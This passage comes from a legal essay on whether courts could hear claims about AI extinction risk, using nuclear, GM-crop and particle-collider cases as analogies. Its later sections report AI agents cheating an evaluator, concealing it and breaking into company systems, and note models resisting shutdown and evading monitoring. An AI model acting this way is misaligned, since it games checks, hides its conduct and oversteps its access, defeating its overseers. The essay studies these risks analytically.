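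On the risk of a catastrophic accident, the committee noted that the claim was highly controversial even among scientists and that it could not establish whether the claim was correct (paragraph 5.6). This is discouraging for anyone who wants to bring a claim about AI, because the committee treated scientific disagreement as a reason to go no further. Druzin and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from such disagreement in their precautionary argument.

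The Human Rights Committee found that no individual could complain about the danger of nuclear weapons, but it repeated its view that they are among the greatest threats to the right to life. It evidently considered the two positions compatible, and it sharpened its view of the threat in its General Comment 36 of 2018.

Ten years later, the Human Rights Committee also declared a complaint from a much larger group inadmissible. In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the complainants objected to their government's stance on nuclear weapons, which left room for their use. They had to show that this stance had already violated the right to life of each of them, or was about to, and the committee found that they had not.

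### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

Two weeks before the decision on the French tests, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion, so nobody had to qualify as a victim.

The judges wrote that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time" and could destroy all civilisation. They said that using these weapons would be a serious danger to future generations, and that the environment represents the living space and health of human beings, "including generations unborn". They treated the danger to future people as a fact to bear in mind when applying the existing law on force and armed conflict, but did not say that future people hold rights.

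The right to life also played a limited part. The judges held that it still applies in war, but that whether a particular killing violates it depends on the law of armed conflict. That law requires armies, for instance, to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful.

The court could not say definitively whether nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. The court cited every state's right to survive and the long reliance of several states on nuclear deterrence. It also lacked the facts to rule out every possible use, such as a small weapon fired at warships on the high seas. Three of the seven dissenters thought that nuclear weapons were unlawful in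 all circumstances.

The judges did agree unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. *The Nuclear Disarmament Cases* (2017) takes up this part of the opinion. The Marshall Islands later tried to enforce the duty to negotiate against Britain, India and Pakistan. In 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without examining the duty, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

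### Genetically modified crops

The state government of Saxony-Anhalt challenged Germany's Genetic Engineering Act because of the restrictions it placed on growers and researchers. The Act set up a partly public register of fields with genetically modified crops and clarified when growers are liable to neighbouring farmers whose harvests their crops affect.

In *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. The judges reasoned that genetic engineering intervenes in the basic structures of life, that its consequences are very hard or impossible to reverse, and that modified material is difficult to contain once it is in the environment. Because scientists had not settled the long-term effects, parliament had a particular duty of care. It also had to respect its responsibility for future generations under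 Article 20a.

Parliament had extended the Act to the unintended consequences of approved field trials. The judges agreed, since an organism that spreads by accident is no less dangerous than one released on purpose. They also rejected the objection that the register would help vandals find the fields, because the police and the criminal courts could deal with vandalism and informing the public was a legitimate aim in itself.

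The duty of care is of limited use to a worried citizen, because the Federal Constitutional Court used it to justify a law that parliament had already passed. The court did not say that anyone could sue for a stricter law, but it did suggest that parliament might have failed in its responsibility for natural resources if it had left accidental spread unsupervised.

### Reactor, weapon or crop

None of these decisions dealt with AI, so any comparison is an inference. A dangerous AI system resembles a nuclear reactor while a company controls it, and it resembles a genetically modified crop once the company has published it. The comparison with weapons fits military AI best, but it is the least helpful of the three to a claimant.

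Courts would probably give a government more freedom with military AI than with civilian AI, as the German court did with nerve gas. The government could keep the details secret, and it would not be responsible for an attack by another country's systems. It might also argue that it needs advanced AI to survive against a rival. The International Court of Justice left a similar argument open even for weapons that could destroy civilisation, although it was considering self-defence in an extreme emergency, not a race to develop a technology. The German judges' point about passive hazards would not help the government, however, because AI agents, unlike sarin shells, carry out tasks by themselves.

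The Kalkar standard would be very demanding for civilian AI. If the accepted probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm grows, the accepted probability of an accident that causes extinction would have to be minute. Developers could not dismiss loss of control as a residual risk if tests had shown a specific way it might happen. If nobody knew how to make a system safe enough, the licensing authority would have to refuse the licence, however useful the system was.

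However, the judges found this standard in the Atomic Energy Act and did not say that the constitution requires it for every dangerous technology. Without a similar licensing law for AI, a claimant would have to rely on the duty to protect and the lenient test from the nerve gas case. She could cite the duty to recognise dangers in time and ask what the government has done to investigate AI. A government that had done nothing would find even this modest demand hard to answer.

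The prototype argument would be weaker for AI. Parliament could let one breeder reactor go ahead and decide years later whether to build more, but an AI company can run thousands of copies of a new model as soon as it is trained, so there may be no later chance to decide.

It is also unclear whether a court could assess the danger. Engineers at Beznau II could estimate the probability of an accident from the plant's design, but nobody can estimate the probability of losing control of AI as reliably. Tests can show whether a model resists shutdown or evades monitoring, but not whether competing companies will skip safety checks, which is closer to predicting decisions in Moscow. A claimant would therefore do better to base her case on test results than on forecasts of a race between companies.

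She would also face the problem on which the Swiss neighbours lost their case. Extinction is serious, but its imminence is very hard to prove, and it threatens everyone alike. There is no equivalent of the zone where the authorities handed out iodine tablets. Even people living next to a data centre would have no stronger claim, since an AI system that escaped control would not harm them first.

The reasoning in the gene technology judgment applies well to published AI models, because their developers cannot recall them and scientists have not settled their long-term effects. The analogy is imperfect, though, because seeds reproduce without help, while a model needs a computer to run. The court also based the special duty of care partly on Article 20a, which may not cover software.

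Its reasoning would be most useful to a parliament that had already regulated AI. Suppose a law required developers to register their most powerful models, test them before publication and pay for any damage the models cause. Companies would object that the law restricts their freedom of research and occupation, and that nobody has proved the danger. Parliament could reply that the science is unsettled and publication is irreversible, as it successfully did for modified crops.

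## The Large Hadron Collider: a lawsuit about the end of the world

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel under the border between Switzerland and France. CERN, a research organisation run by European states, built it to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started up in 2008, a small group of critics warned that the collisions might destroy the Earth. They brought cases in Switzerland, Germany, the United States and the European Court of Human Rights, so judges have already dealt with claims that a new technology could kill everyone.

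Under some theories of gravity, such collisions could create microscopic black holes, tiny amounts of extremely compressed matter. The critics, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that one might survive inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

CERN's defenders answered that nobody knew whether the collisions would produce black holes. If they did, physicists expected the black holes to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. Even if Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing any harm. Astronomers also observe certain very dense stars that could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy stars. In a 2008 safety report, Ellis, Giudice and three colleagues at CERN's theory division examined black holes and other hypothetical dangers and found no risk.

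### Cases that never reached the science

A Swiss court dismissed a suit against CERN because treaties protect it from legal proceedings in Switzerland. *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson's 2009 article in the *Tennessee Law Review*, describes this suit and the others that followed.

Critics from Switzerland, Germany and Austria also complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the collider violated the right to life. They asked for interim measures, an emergency order to stop the machine while the case was pending. The judges refused on 29 August 2008, three days after the critics filed the complaint, according to the blog site Science 2.0. They left the right-to-life claim for later, as Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported. The refusal is weak evidence about the law, because it came in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

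Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish writer, sued in Hawaii under an American statute that requires the government to study the environmental effects of its major projects. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit in September 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. The United States had helped pay for the collider, but she thought its contribution too small to bring the project under the statute, and suggested that the plaintiffs turn to politics. But she also wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists". Zyga (2010) reported in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* that the case failed again that year for lack of a "credible threat of harm".

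### The German complaint

CERN has legal immunity, so a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, sued Germany instead. Germany is a member of CERN with a vote on its council, and she wanted the government to use its influence there to keep the collider at energies that older machines had already used safely. She said that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left.

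The German government considered the collider safe. *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008), written for parliament's research service, also examined the fear of black holes. Lübbert revised the paper five days before the planned launch.

Administrative courts in Cologne and Münster refused to grant an emergency order in 2008. On 18 February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint (2 BvR 2502/08), but the judges set out in detail what the state owes people when someone warns of the end of the world.

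The judges did not require her to finish the ordinary proceedings first, because the collider would probably reach the energy she feared before those proceedings ended, and if she was right, her rights would be lost for good (paragraph 8). They also did not object that she was in no more danger than anyone else on Earth.

### When a theoretical danger touches a right

The Federal Constitutional Court held in paragraph 12 that a purely theoretical danger to life can, in exceptional cases, count as an interference with a fundamental right. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If many people might die or be seriously injured, an early sign that events are moving in that direction is enough in principle. If a scientific project might cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, that harm must be practically excluded according to the state of science and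 technology.

Under paragraph 13, the authorities must make every effort to recognise dangers early where accepted science leaves room for reasonable doubt about whether harm will occur. The duty is stronger for catastrophic or apocalyptic harm. It applies if there is a comprehensible way the harm could occur, and scientists either discuss that possibility or at least cannot completely rule it out. The state must then take suitable precautions, and if it is taking part in creating the risk, it must stop doing so.

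Hypothetical chains of events that lie beyond the limits of reasonable doubt count only as residual risk, as in *Kalkar*. The state may accept such risks for research, but only after it has used the available sources of knowledge and had experts assess the danger (paragraph 14).

These rules favour a complainant more than the usual test for the duty to protect, which is lenient towards the state. But the judges also kept that test, and added that a complainant must first show that a danger exists (paragraph 15).

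### Why the warning failed

The complainant argued that the state had to limit the experiments until someone had disproved the warning by observation. The judges rejected this, reasoning that if every public warning created a duty to disprove it, authorities could no longer tell "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies" from the warnings they must follow up (paragraph 16).

Some scientists had discussed the danger. But according to the evidence before the court, even they claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. Most physicists who had studied the question thought those assumptions impossible (paragraph 21). The judges held that an idea does not cast serious doubt on established science just because nobody has disproved it. The government had to consider all tenable scientific views but did not have to follow each of them.

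The judges then explained that a coherent warning needs more than general distrust of the laws of physics. Anyone who casts doubt on an advanced science has to address attempts to refute those laws, at a reasonable professional level, and cannot rely on assumptions that contradict accepted knowledge (paragraph 24). The complainant had relied partly on ideas she called "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity". By her own account, nobody had published them as part of the argument or worked them out even in outline.

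Others must also be able to check the proposed chain of events independently. The complainant had in effect argued that the experiments were dangerous because they might cause the disaster she described. If that were enough, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a disaster to match it (paragraph 25).

The judges also held that the size of the harm does not excuse a gap in the argument, even if the harm is the destruction of the Earth (paragraph 26). They contrasted the case with their earlier nuclear rulings, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and disagreed only about whether engineers could contain it. Here, whether the danger existed was in dispute. So a low probability can be enough, but only once the claimant has explained how the harm could happen.

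This seems a sensible way to stop claimants from winning by multiplying an invented probability by an enormous loss, but it disadvantages a claimant who faces a real danger that nobody understands yet. She can still rely on the state's duty to investigate, but the judges held that isolated warnings do not strengthen that duty.

### The later German rulings

The ordinary proceedings continued in Cologne, where the administrative court heard Rössler and two scientists representing CERN for three hours in early 2011, then rejected the claim because the dangers were only theoretical. According to OpEdNews' *German Court Calls for Collider Safety Conference*, the presiding judge also said it should be possible to discuss the safety reports at a conference. The article, written by a campaign group, describes this remark as a call on the government to act, but the words it quotes are milder.

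The higher administrative court in Münster rejected the claim in October 2012. It saw no evidence to doubt CERN's safety reports, AFP reported in *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). Those reports dated from 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. The German courts therefore relied heavily on CERN's own published safety assessments.

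### Can judges trust experts who want the experiment?

Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, thought that judges should examine such reports much more closely. He worried that courts would treat any sufficiently difficult science as beyond their ability to judge, though he did not expect a disaster or want to close the collider. He mentioned artificial intelligence among the technologies that might lead to similar cases.

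American courts can act to prevent harm even when it is unlikely. In 1946 a railway company asked a court to stop a coal mine from removing the pillars that held up a mountainside above the tracks. A landslide onto a passing train was improbable, but the appeal judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson considered this decision the best precedent for a case about the end of the world.

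The usual legal tests give strange results in this case. A court deciding whether to stop an activity until trial compares the harm to each side, and the end of the world outweighs any delay to research. The decision therefore depends on whether the plaintiff has raised "serious questions", which a judge without training in particle physics cannot easily assess. American judges can also ask whether an expert's theory is testable and widely accepted. But the only test that could prove the critics right would destroy the Earth, and the scientists whose acceptance counts are the ones who want to run the experiment.

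Cost-benefit analysis did no better. The American judge Richard Posner had tried it on an older collider on Long Island. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a risk of one in ten million per year over ten years, which gave an expected loss of $500 million. He put the benefits of the research at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion, so the project had a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed two of the guesses slightly, raising the yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. The Project now had a net gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the loss to account for future lives, but including it still leaves a gain of about $950 million. A calculation cannot decide a case if small changes to invented numbers reverse the result.

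Johnson proposed that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion instead of trying to redo the physics. They would consider four things:

- **The theory.** How new is it, and how often has it changed? In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make black holes. By 2001 others had shown that the new collider might. The next safety argument was that black holes would evaporate, but CERN stopped relying on this after a physicist questioned it, and turned to evidence from dense stars.
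- **The work.** How likely are errors in the data, the calculations or the assumptions? In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield five megatons. They had overlooked how one ingredient would react, and the bomb yielded fifteen.
- **The group.** Do the scientists listen to outsiders, and can members of the group express doubts without damaging their careers?
- **The interests.** Who wrote the safety assessment, and what did they stand to lose? Johnson found that every author of the two main papers on black holes at the collider had ties to CERN. He compared this to a drug company that approves its own drug.

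The possibility of error matters most when experts give a very small risk. Johnson took this point from the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. If X is the disaster and A means that the experts' argument is sound, the total probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose experts put the risk at one in a billion. Journals in the life sciences retract about 6.3 of every 100,000 papers, so assume the experts' argument has the same chance of being wrong. Assume also, for illustration, that the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The total risk is then about one in 16 million, roughly 64 times the experts' figure.

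Johnson accepted that critics should have to point to an actual mistake in debates among scientists, but not when the scientists' work justifies exposing other people to danger. When others asked why physicists would risk their own children's lives, he answered that physicists might still accept a higher risk than the public would. In a paper on the Long Island collider, four physicists had described an upper limit of one in 5,000 on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They revised the paper after another physicist, Adrian Kent, criticised its reasoning. This supports Johnson's view that safety claims need outside scrutiny, although it also shows physicists correcting each other without a court.

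His method can show that an estimate of one in a billion is too confident, but it has a larger gap because it cannot provide the probability of disaster if the experts are wrong. In the example, that probability was invented, and it determines almost the whole result. Changes in the safety arguments are also ambiguous evidence, since careful scientists should abandon an argument once they find a weakness in it.

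The German judges, who did not mention Johnson, give a further reason for caution. They held that the government must weigh scientific disputes, and that courts only check whether it has done so responsibly. Doubts about CERN's independence would not have made the complainant's warning coherent. Such doubts might have helped her challenge the government's assessment, but the judges made that difficult too, dismissing her objection that the government had adopted the majority view without examining it.

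### What the decision is worth as a precedent

The 2010 decision came from a three-judge chamber, which handles complaints that raise no new constitutional question. The court's important rulings come from its two senates of eight judges each. The chamber said the case had no fundamental importance because earlier nuclear rulings, including *Kalkar*, had already settled the law. A refusal to hear a complaint does not bind other courts as a senate judgment does. Because the complaint failed for lack of a coherent warning, the judges also did not have to apply their strict rules on apocalyptic harm.

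The decision gained authority in 2021, when all eight judges of the Federal Constitutional Court's First Senate cited it in *Neubauer*. Paragraph 114 of that judgment discusses the claimed right to an ecological minimum standard of living. There the judges observed that other fundamental rights already require the state to protect people against environmental degradation "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions", citing paragraph 13 of the collider decision. In the next paragraph they wrote of the state's duty to avert "existential threats" on that scale. The climate judgment therefore connects the protection of fundamental rights with a case about human extinction.

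The citation is brief, though, and the judges did not repeat the rule that apocalyptic harm must be practically excluded. They were satisfied that, with the necessary efforts, it "does seem possible" to prevent catastrophic conditions, as far as Germany can contribute. This is a much weaker demand, perhaps because Germany cannot stop climate change alone, but a government facing a claim about AI would certainly quote it.

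### The test as a checklist

The judges did not set out their test as a list, but their reasoning comes down to these questions:

1. Could the activity cause catastrophic or apocalyptic harm to life or health?
2. Does the warning describe, step by step, how the harm could occur, in a way that others can check?
3. Is the warning consistent with accepted knowledge, and does it answer the main attempts to refute it?
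4. Do scientists discuss the possibility, or are they at least unable to exclude it, for reasons that go beyond a lack of disproof?
5. Has the state gathered the available knowledge and had experts assess the risk?
6. Does the state only allow the activity, or does it also take part?
7. Has the state done nothing, or taken measures that are obviously unsuitable or completely inadequate?

### From the collider to AI

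The German judges considered only a physics experiment, so applying this test to AI is an inference. It would fill an important gap in the argument from nuclear law, because the strict standard in *Kalkar* came from the Atomic Energy Act and AI has no such statute. In the collider decision, the chamber derived the same standard from the right to life itself. A claimant could therefore argue that extinction by AI must be practically excluded even if parliament has never passed a licensing law.

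She would first need a coherent warning, and whether existing warnings about AI are good enough depends on the evidence for them. If she had one, the size of the harm would help her, because the state could then be required to act even if the probability was low.

The state's duties would also depend on its own role. The judges' reasoning suggests that a government would have to stop if it trained a dangerous system itself or helped to run the project. If it merely allowed a private company to train one, it would have to take suitable precautions but could largely choose which ones. Immunity would not be an obstacle, because AI companies have no protection comparable to CERN's. The chamber left open whether Germany must protect people against dangers from an international organisation to which it belongs (paragraph 27), so the position would be less clear if several states built an advanced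 AI system together.

A government would find it harder to rely on established science in a case about AI than it did with the collider. Physicists could cite cosmic rays and old stars as evidence that similar collisions had already happened many times without disaster. There is no comparable record of systems more capable than people operating safely. But the claimant would have no settled theory either, and the judges do not require the state to act on unproven theories.

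Because the test protects only life and health, it would cover loss of control only where that could lead to deaths or serious injuries.

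## Whether warnings about AI meet the courts' standard of evidence

The complainant in the collider case lost because she could not explain how the disaster would happen, and because most physicists who had studied the question thought it impossible. In the climate cases, the governments accepted the basic science. The evidence about AI lies somewhere between the two. Many scientists in the field take the danger seriously, but they disagree widely about its size, and nobody can measure it. No court has assessed this evidence, so any view of how a court would judge it is an inference.

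### What AI researchers believe

The main survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses it as the benchmark for human opinion. Katja Grace and her colleagues invited people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal, and about 15 percent, or 2,778 people, took part. Some of them were asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

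At least half of these researchers therefore put the risk at 5 percent or more. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Physicists never put the risk from the collider anywhere near this high.

A government would reply that 85 percent of those invited did not answer, and that worried people are more likely to fill in such a survey. Who answers does matter. People who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard, for example, gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began. But even if every researcher who ignored the 2023 invitation thinks the risk is zero, 5.7 percent of all those invited (37.8 percent of the 15 percent who answered), or about one in eighteen, would see at least a 10 percent chance.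 The government could then say that most researchers rule the danger out, but not that only a few eccentrics believe in it.

The wording is a bigger problem for a claimant because the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who expects everyone to die could give the same answer as one who expects people to survive without power. The results therefore don't provide a separate probability of extinction, which a claim based on the right to life needs more than a claim about self-government does.

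The answers also vary with the wording in ways that real measurements would not. The 19 percent that Salib and Goldstein cite matches the mean answer to a narrower question in the same survey, which asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. That mean is higher than the mean for the wider question, although an event cannot be more likely than a wider one that includes it. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a judge would see that the figures are rough impressions.

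Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published figures from below 0.01 percent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects high estimates given that year by current and former employees of leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if governments neither regulate nor coordinate a slowdown. These estimates cover different periods and rest on different conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

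The November 2026 paper put the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. A lawyer should leave the result out of the case file because the models learned from human writing, so their answers probably reflect the human debate rather than add an independent opinion.

### Loss of control in the scientific reports

Expert reports give reasons as well as numbers, and the reasons matter more under the collider decision. The countries that attended a 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the first such report. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser.

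Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. This might happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. The experts more or less agree on what could go wrong, but according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, their views on how likely it is vary widely.

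Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the work, told the news site Transformer that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the year before publication. The site's article, *Yoshua Bengio*, reports that some leading models had since shown early signs of deception and cheating.

A more serious case followed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help, got around restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines the incident using disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group.

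The panel is a new United Nations body, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. He said that three conditions researchers had long named for loss of control had now come together in a real system. The conditions are a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as any case in which people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt a system that acts by itself. A failure that lasts an afternoon could meet that definition. Irreversible loss of control would matter most in a rights claim, and in this case people did stop the agents.

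The incident therefore proves less than its most alarming details suggest, but it does show that one step of the feared disaster has occurred. The collider critics could never show that for any step of theirs. The panel did not predict severe loss of control or estimate when it might happen, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety.

### The UN panel and the climate panel

Judges in both climate cases could accept the danger as fact because the IPCC had established it. Claimants in AI cases would benefit greatly if the UN panel on AI could establish the danger of AI in the same way.

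The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported. The panel (2026) published a preliminary report in July, the September brief on the incident, and a November brief on what countries need to benefit from AI. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

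A claimant could immediately use findings from the preliminary report. It says that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have tried to avoid being shut down by violating their safety instructions. Models may also recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good test results weaker evidence of safety. The report warns of catastrophic outcomes but does not discuss extinction. The September brief, as quoted in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), says that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss both as highly unlikely, and that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available".

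The IPCC's work also gave the German judges a carbon budget. The UN panel on AI acknowledges that it has no comparable figure. A court could cite the panel to support the claim that nobody knows how to guarantee control of AI, but not to show that a state has exceeded a specific limit.

The panel also lacks much of what made the Strasbourg judges trust the IPCC. IPCC reports take years and go through several rounds of outside review. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report within three months of its first meeting and released the September brief as an advance unedited version. Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute it later in court, but they don't approve what the UN panel writes. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and none has to endorse every point. This makes the panel more independent but leaves governments freer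 to disagree with it.

Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, sees that trade-off in all such bodies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that they need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that they decline if they lose the balance between the two.

The American vote against the panel weakens it politically, because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States. The vote would matter less at the European Court of Human Rights, since America's European allies voted for the panel. It would be awkward for a European government that helped create the panel to tell judges to ignore its findings.

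Two other limits are more serious. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot assess one of the main ways a state might itself create the danger. The two international reports are also not fully independent, because Bengio led one and chairs the panel behind the other, which cites the first repeatedly. A judge should therefore not count them as two separate confirmations.

### Warnings from inside the companies

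CERN's own scientists said that the collider was safe. In AI, people who build the technology are among those warning about it.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and the sentence containing their request does not mention extinction.

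OpenAI, responding as a company, said it believed that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, according to the text that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the break-in at Hugging Face had led the company to pause its own model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

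Judges tend to believe people who admit something that harms their own interests, but AI companies' warnings may not harm theirs. A slowdown that binds every company may benefit the companies already ahead, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. Tucker and colleagues suspect the second motive, saying that companies hype their models by reporting failures of their own testing as startling machine behaviour.

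Even a cynical judge could still accept the statements as evidence that people with the relevant expertise seriously discuss the danger, so a government could not claim that it had never heard of it. But they do not show that the danger is large. The defendant in a human rights case would be the state, which could also say that it never adopted its companies' opinions.

The preliminary report quotes the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, on the need "to ensure human oversight of technology". The climate judges gave weight to goals that states had set themselves, so this commitment may help a claimant more than any employee's forecast. But it is far vaguer than a temperature limit, and it concerns oversight rather than survival.

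### The case against the warnings

Some of the most careful sceptics expect AI to change the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it with electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think its largest effects will take decades, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They doubt that progress will lead to a superintelligence that nobody can control, and they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than base plans on that one.

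A government could use this view to attack the middle of the claimant's causal chain. It could argue that hospitals, armies, banks and ministries would make many decisions about what to hand over to a very capable system before a catastrophe, and that people can notice problems and change course along the way. The OpenAI incident partly counters this argument, since the agents entered Hugging Face's systems although Hugging Face had not decided to use them. But people noticed and stopped the agents, as these sceptics would expect. The essay also supports a modest claim that, if resilience is the best defence, a state should at least have prepared its hospitals and power grids for failures.

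Another objection, made by Narayanan and Kapoor in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that estimates of extinction risk have no measured basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from past impacts and the laws of motion. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no tested theory for predicting it, so estimates rest only on personal judgment. Forecasters who are good at predicting elections have no track record on events like this one, and their forecasts of extinction can't be scored afterwards.

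This argument seems right, and it rules out lawsuits in which a claimant multiplies 5 percent by eight billion lives and presents the result as fact. But the objection applies equally to LeCun's estimate, so a government that calls 10 percent guesswork cannot then rely on 0.01 percent. Courts also do not always need a number. The German judges asked the collider complainant for a coherent account of how the harm could arise, but not for a percentage.

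Tucker and colleagues dispute the reading of the OpenAI incident. In their view, the system did what its makers built it to do. The makers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and enforced few rules, so the agents took harmful shortcuts. Tucker and colleagues see this as a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight. They warn against treating agents' text as the notes of a mind with intentions, since it only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context. They argue that liability for corporate misconduct would be reason enough to act, without a contested story about catastrophe.

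A judge would not have to decide whether an agent can intend anything. If companies keep building systems that take harmful shortcuts, people are in danger either way, and the duty to protect covers danger from careless companies. The critics' point does weaken the prediction, however. If ordinary precautions would have contained the agents, the incident is little evidence of whether people could contain more capable ones. The panel partly agrees, since it names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But it is more concerned about two problems that better cybersecurity alone would not solve: the way companies now train agents may produce ones that pursue goals nobody gave them and hide what they do, and safeguards may fail once agents can plan around them.

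### How the warnings fare under the collider test

The German judges wanted a warning to describe how the harm could occur, and such a description exists for loss of control. Training rewards a system for reaching a measurable target, and the system finds ways of reaching it that nobody wanted. As the system becomes more capable, it gets better at hiding this, so people trust it with more than they should. Eventually they try to correct it and cannot. The early steps have occurred in tests and at least once outside them, but the last step has not occurred.

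The account needs further steps to end in extinction. Killing people must serve the system's goals or be a side effect of its actions. The system must also have a means of killing that reaches everyone, including people in remote places. Writers on AI have described how this could happen, but nobody has observed any of these further steps. People could also cause extinction by using AI to make a pathogen, without any loss of control. The UN panel says that AI is gradually lowering the expertise such work requires, but that the extent of this risk remains poorly understood.

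An AI claimant could more easily meet the requirement that a warning fit accepted knowledge than the collider complainant could, because she would not have to contradict any law of physics. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that, when the preliminary report appeared, Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Taken alone, this is close to the reasoning that failed in 2010, when the judges held that the lack of a disproof does not make a warning serious. A claimant should instead start with the growing evidence of deceptive behaviour, which Bengio also pointed to.

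Outsiders can check the evidence only in part. METR could investigate the OpenAI incident, and researchers outside the companies can test many models. But the UN panel found that the companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. In the German nerve gas case, the judges did not make the complainants prove what official secrecy concealed. A claimant in an AI case could ask for similar treatment, though in the German case the state itself was keeping the secret. The final steps to extinction present a different problem, because nobody can test them safely when, as with the collider, a conclusive experiment would cause the disaster.

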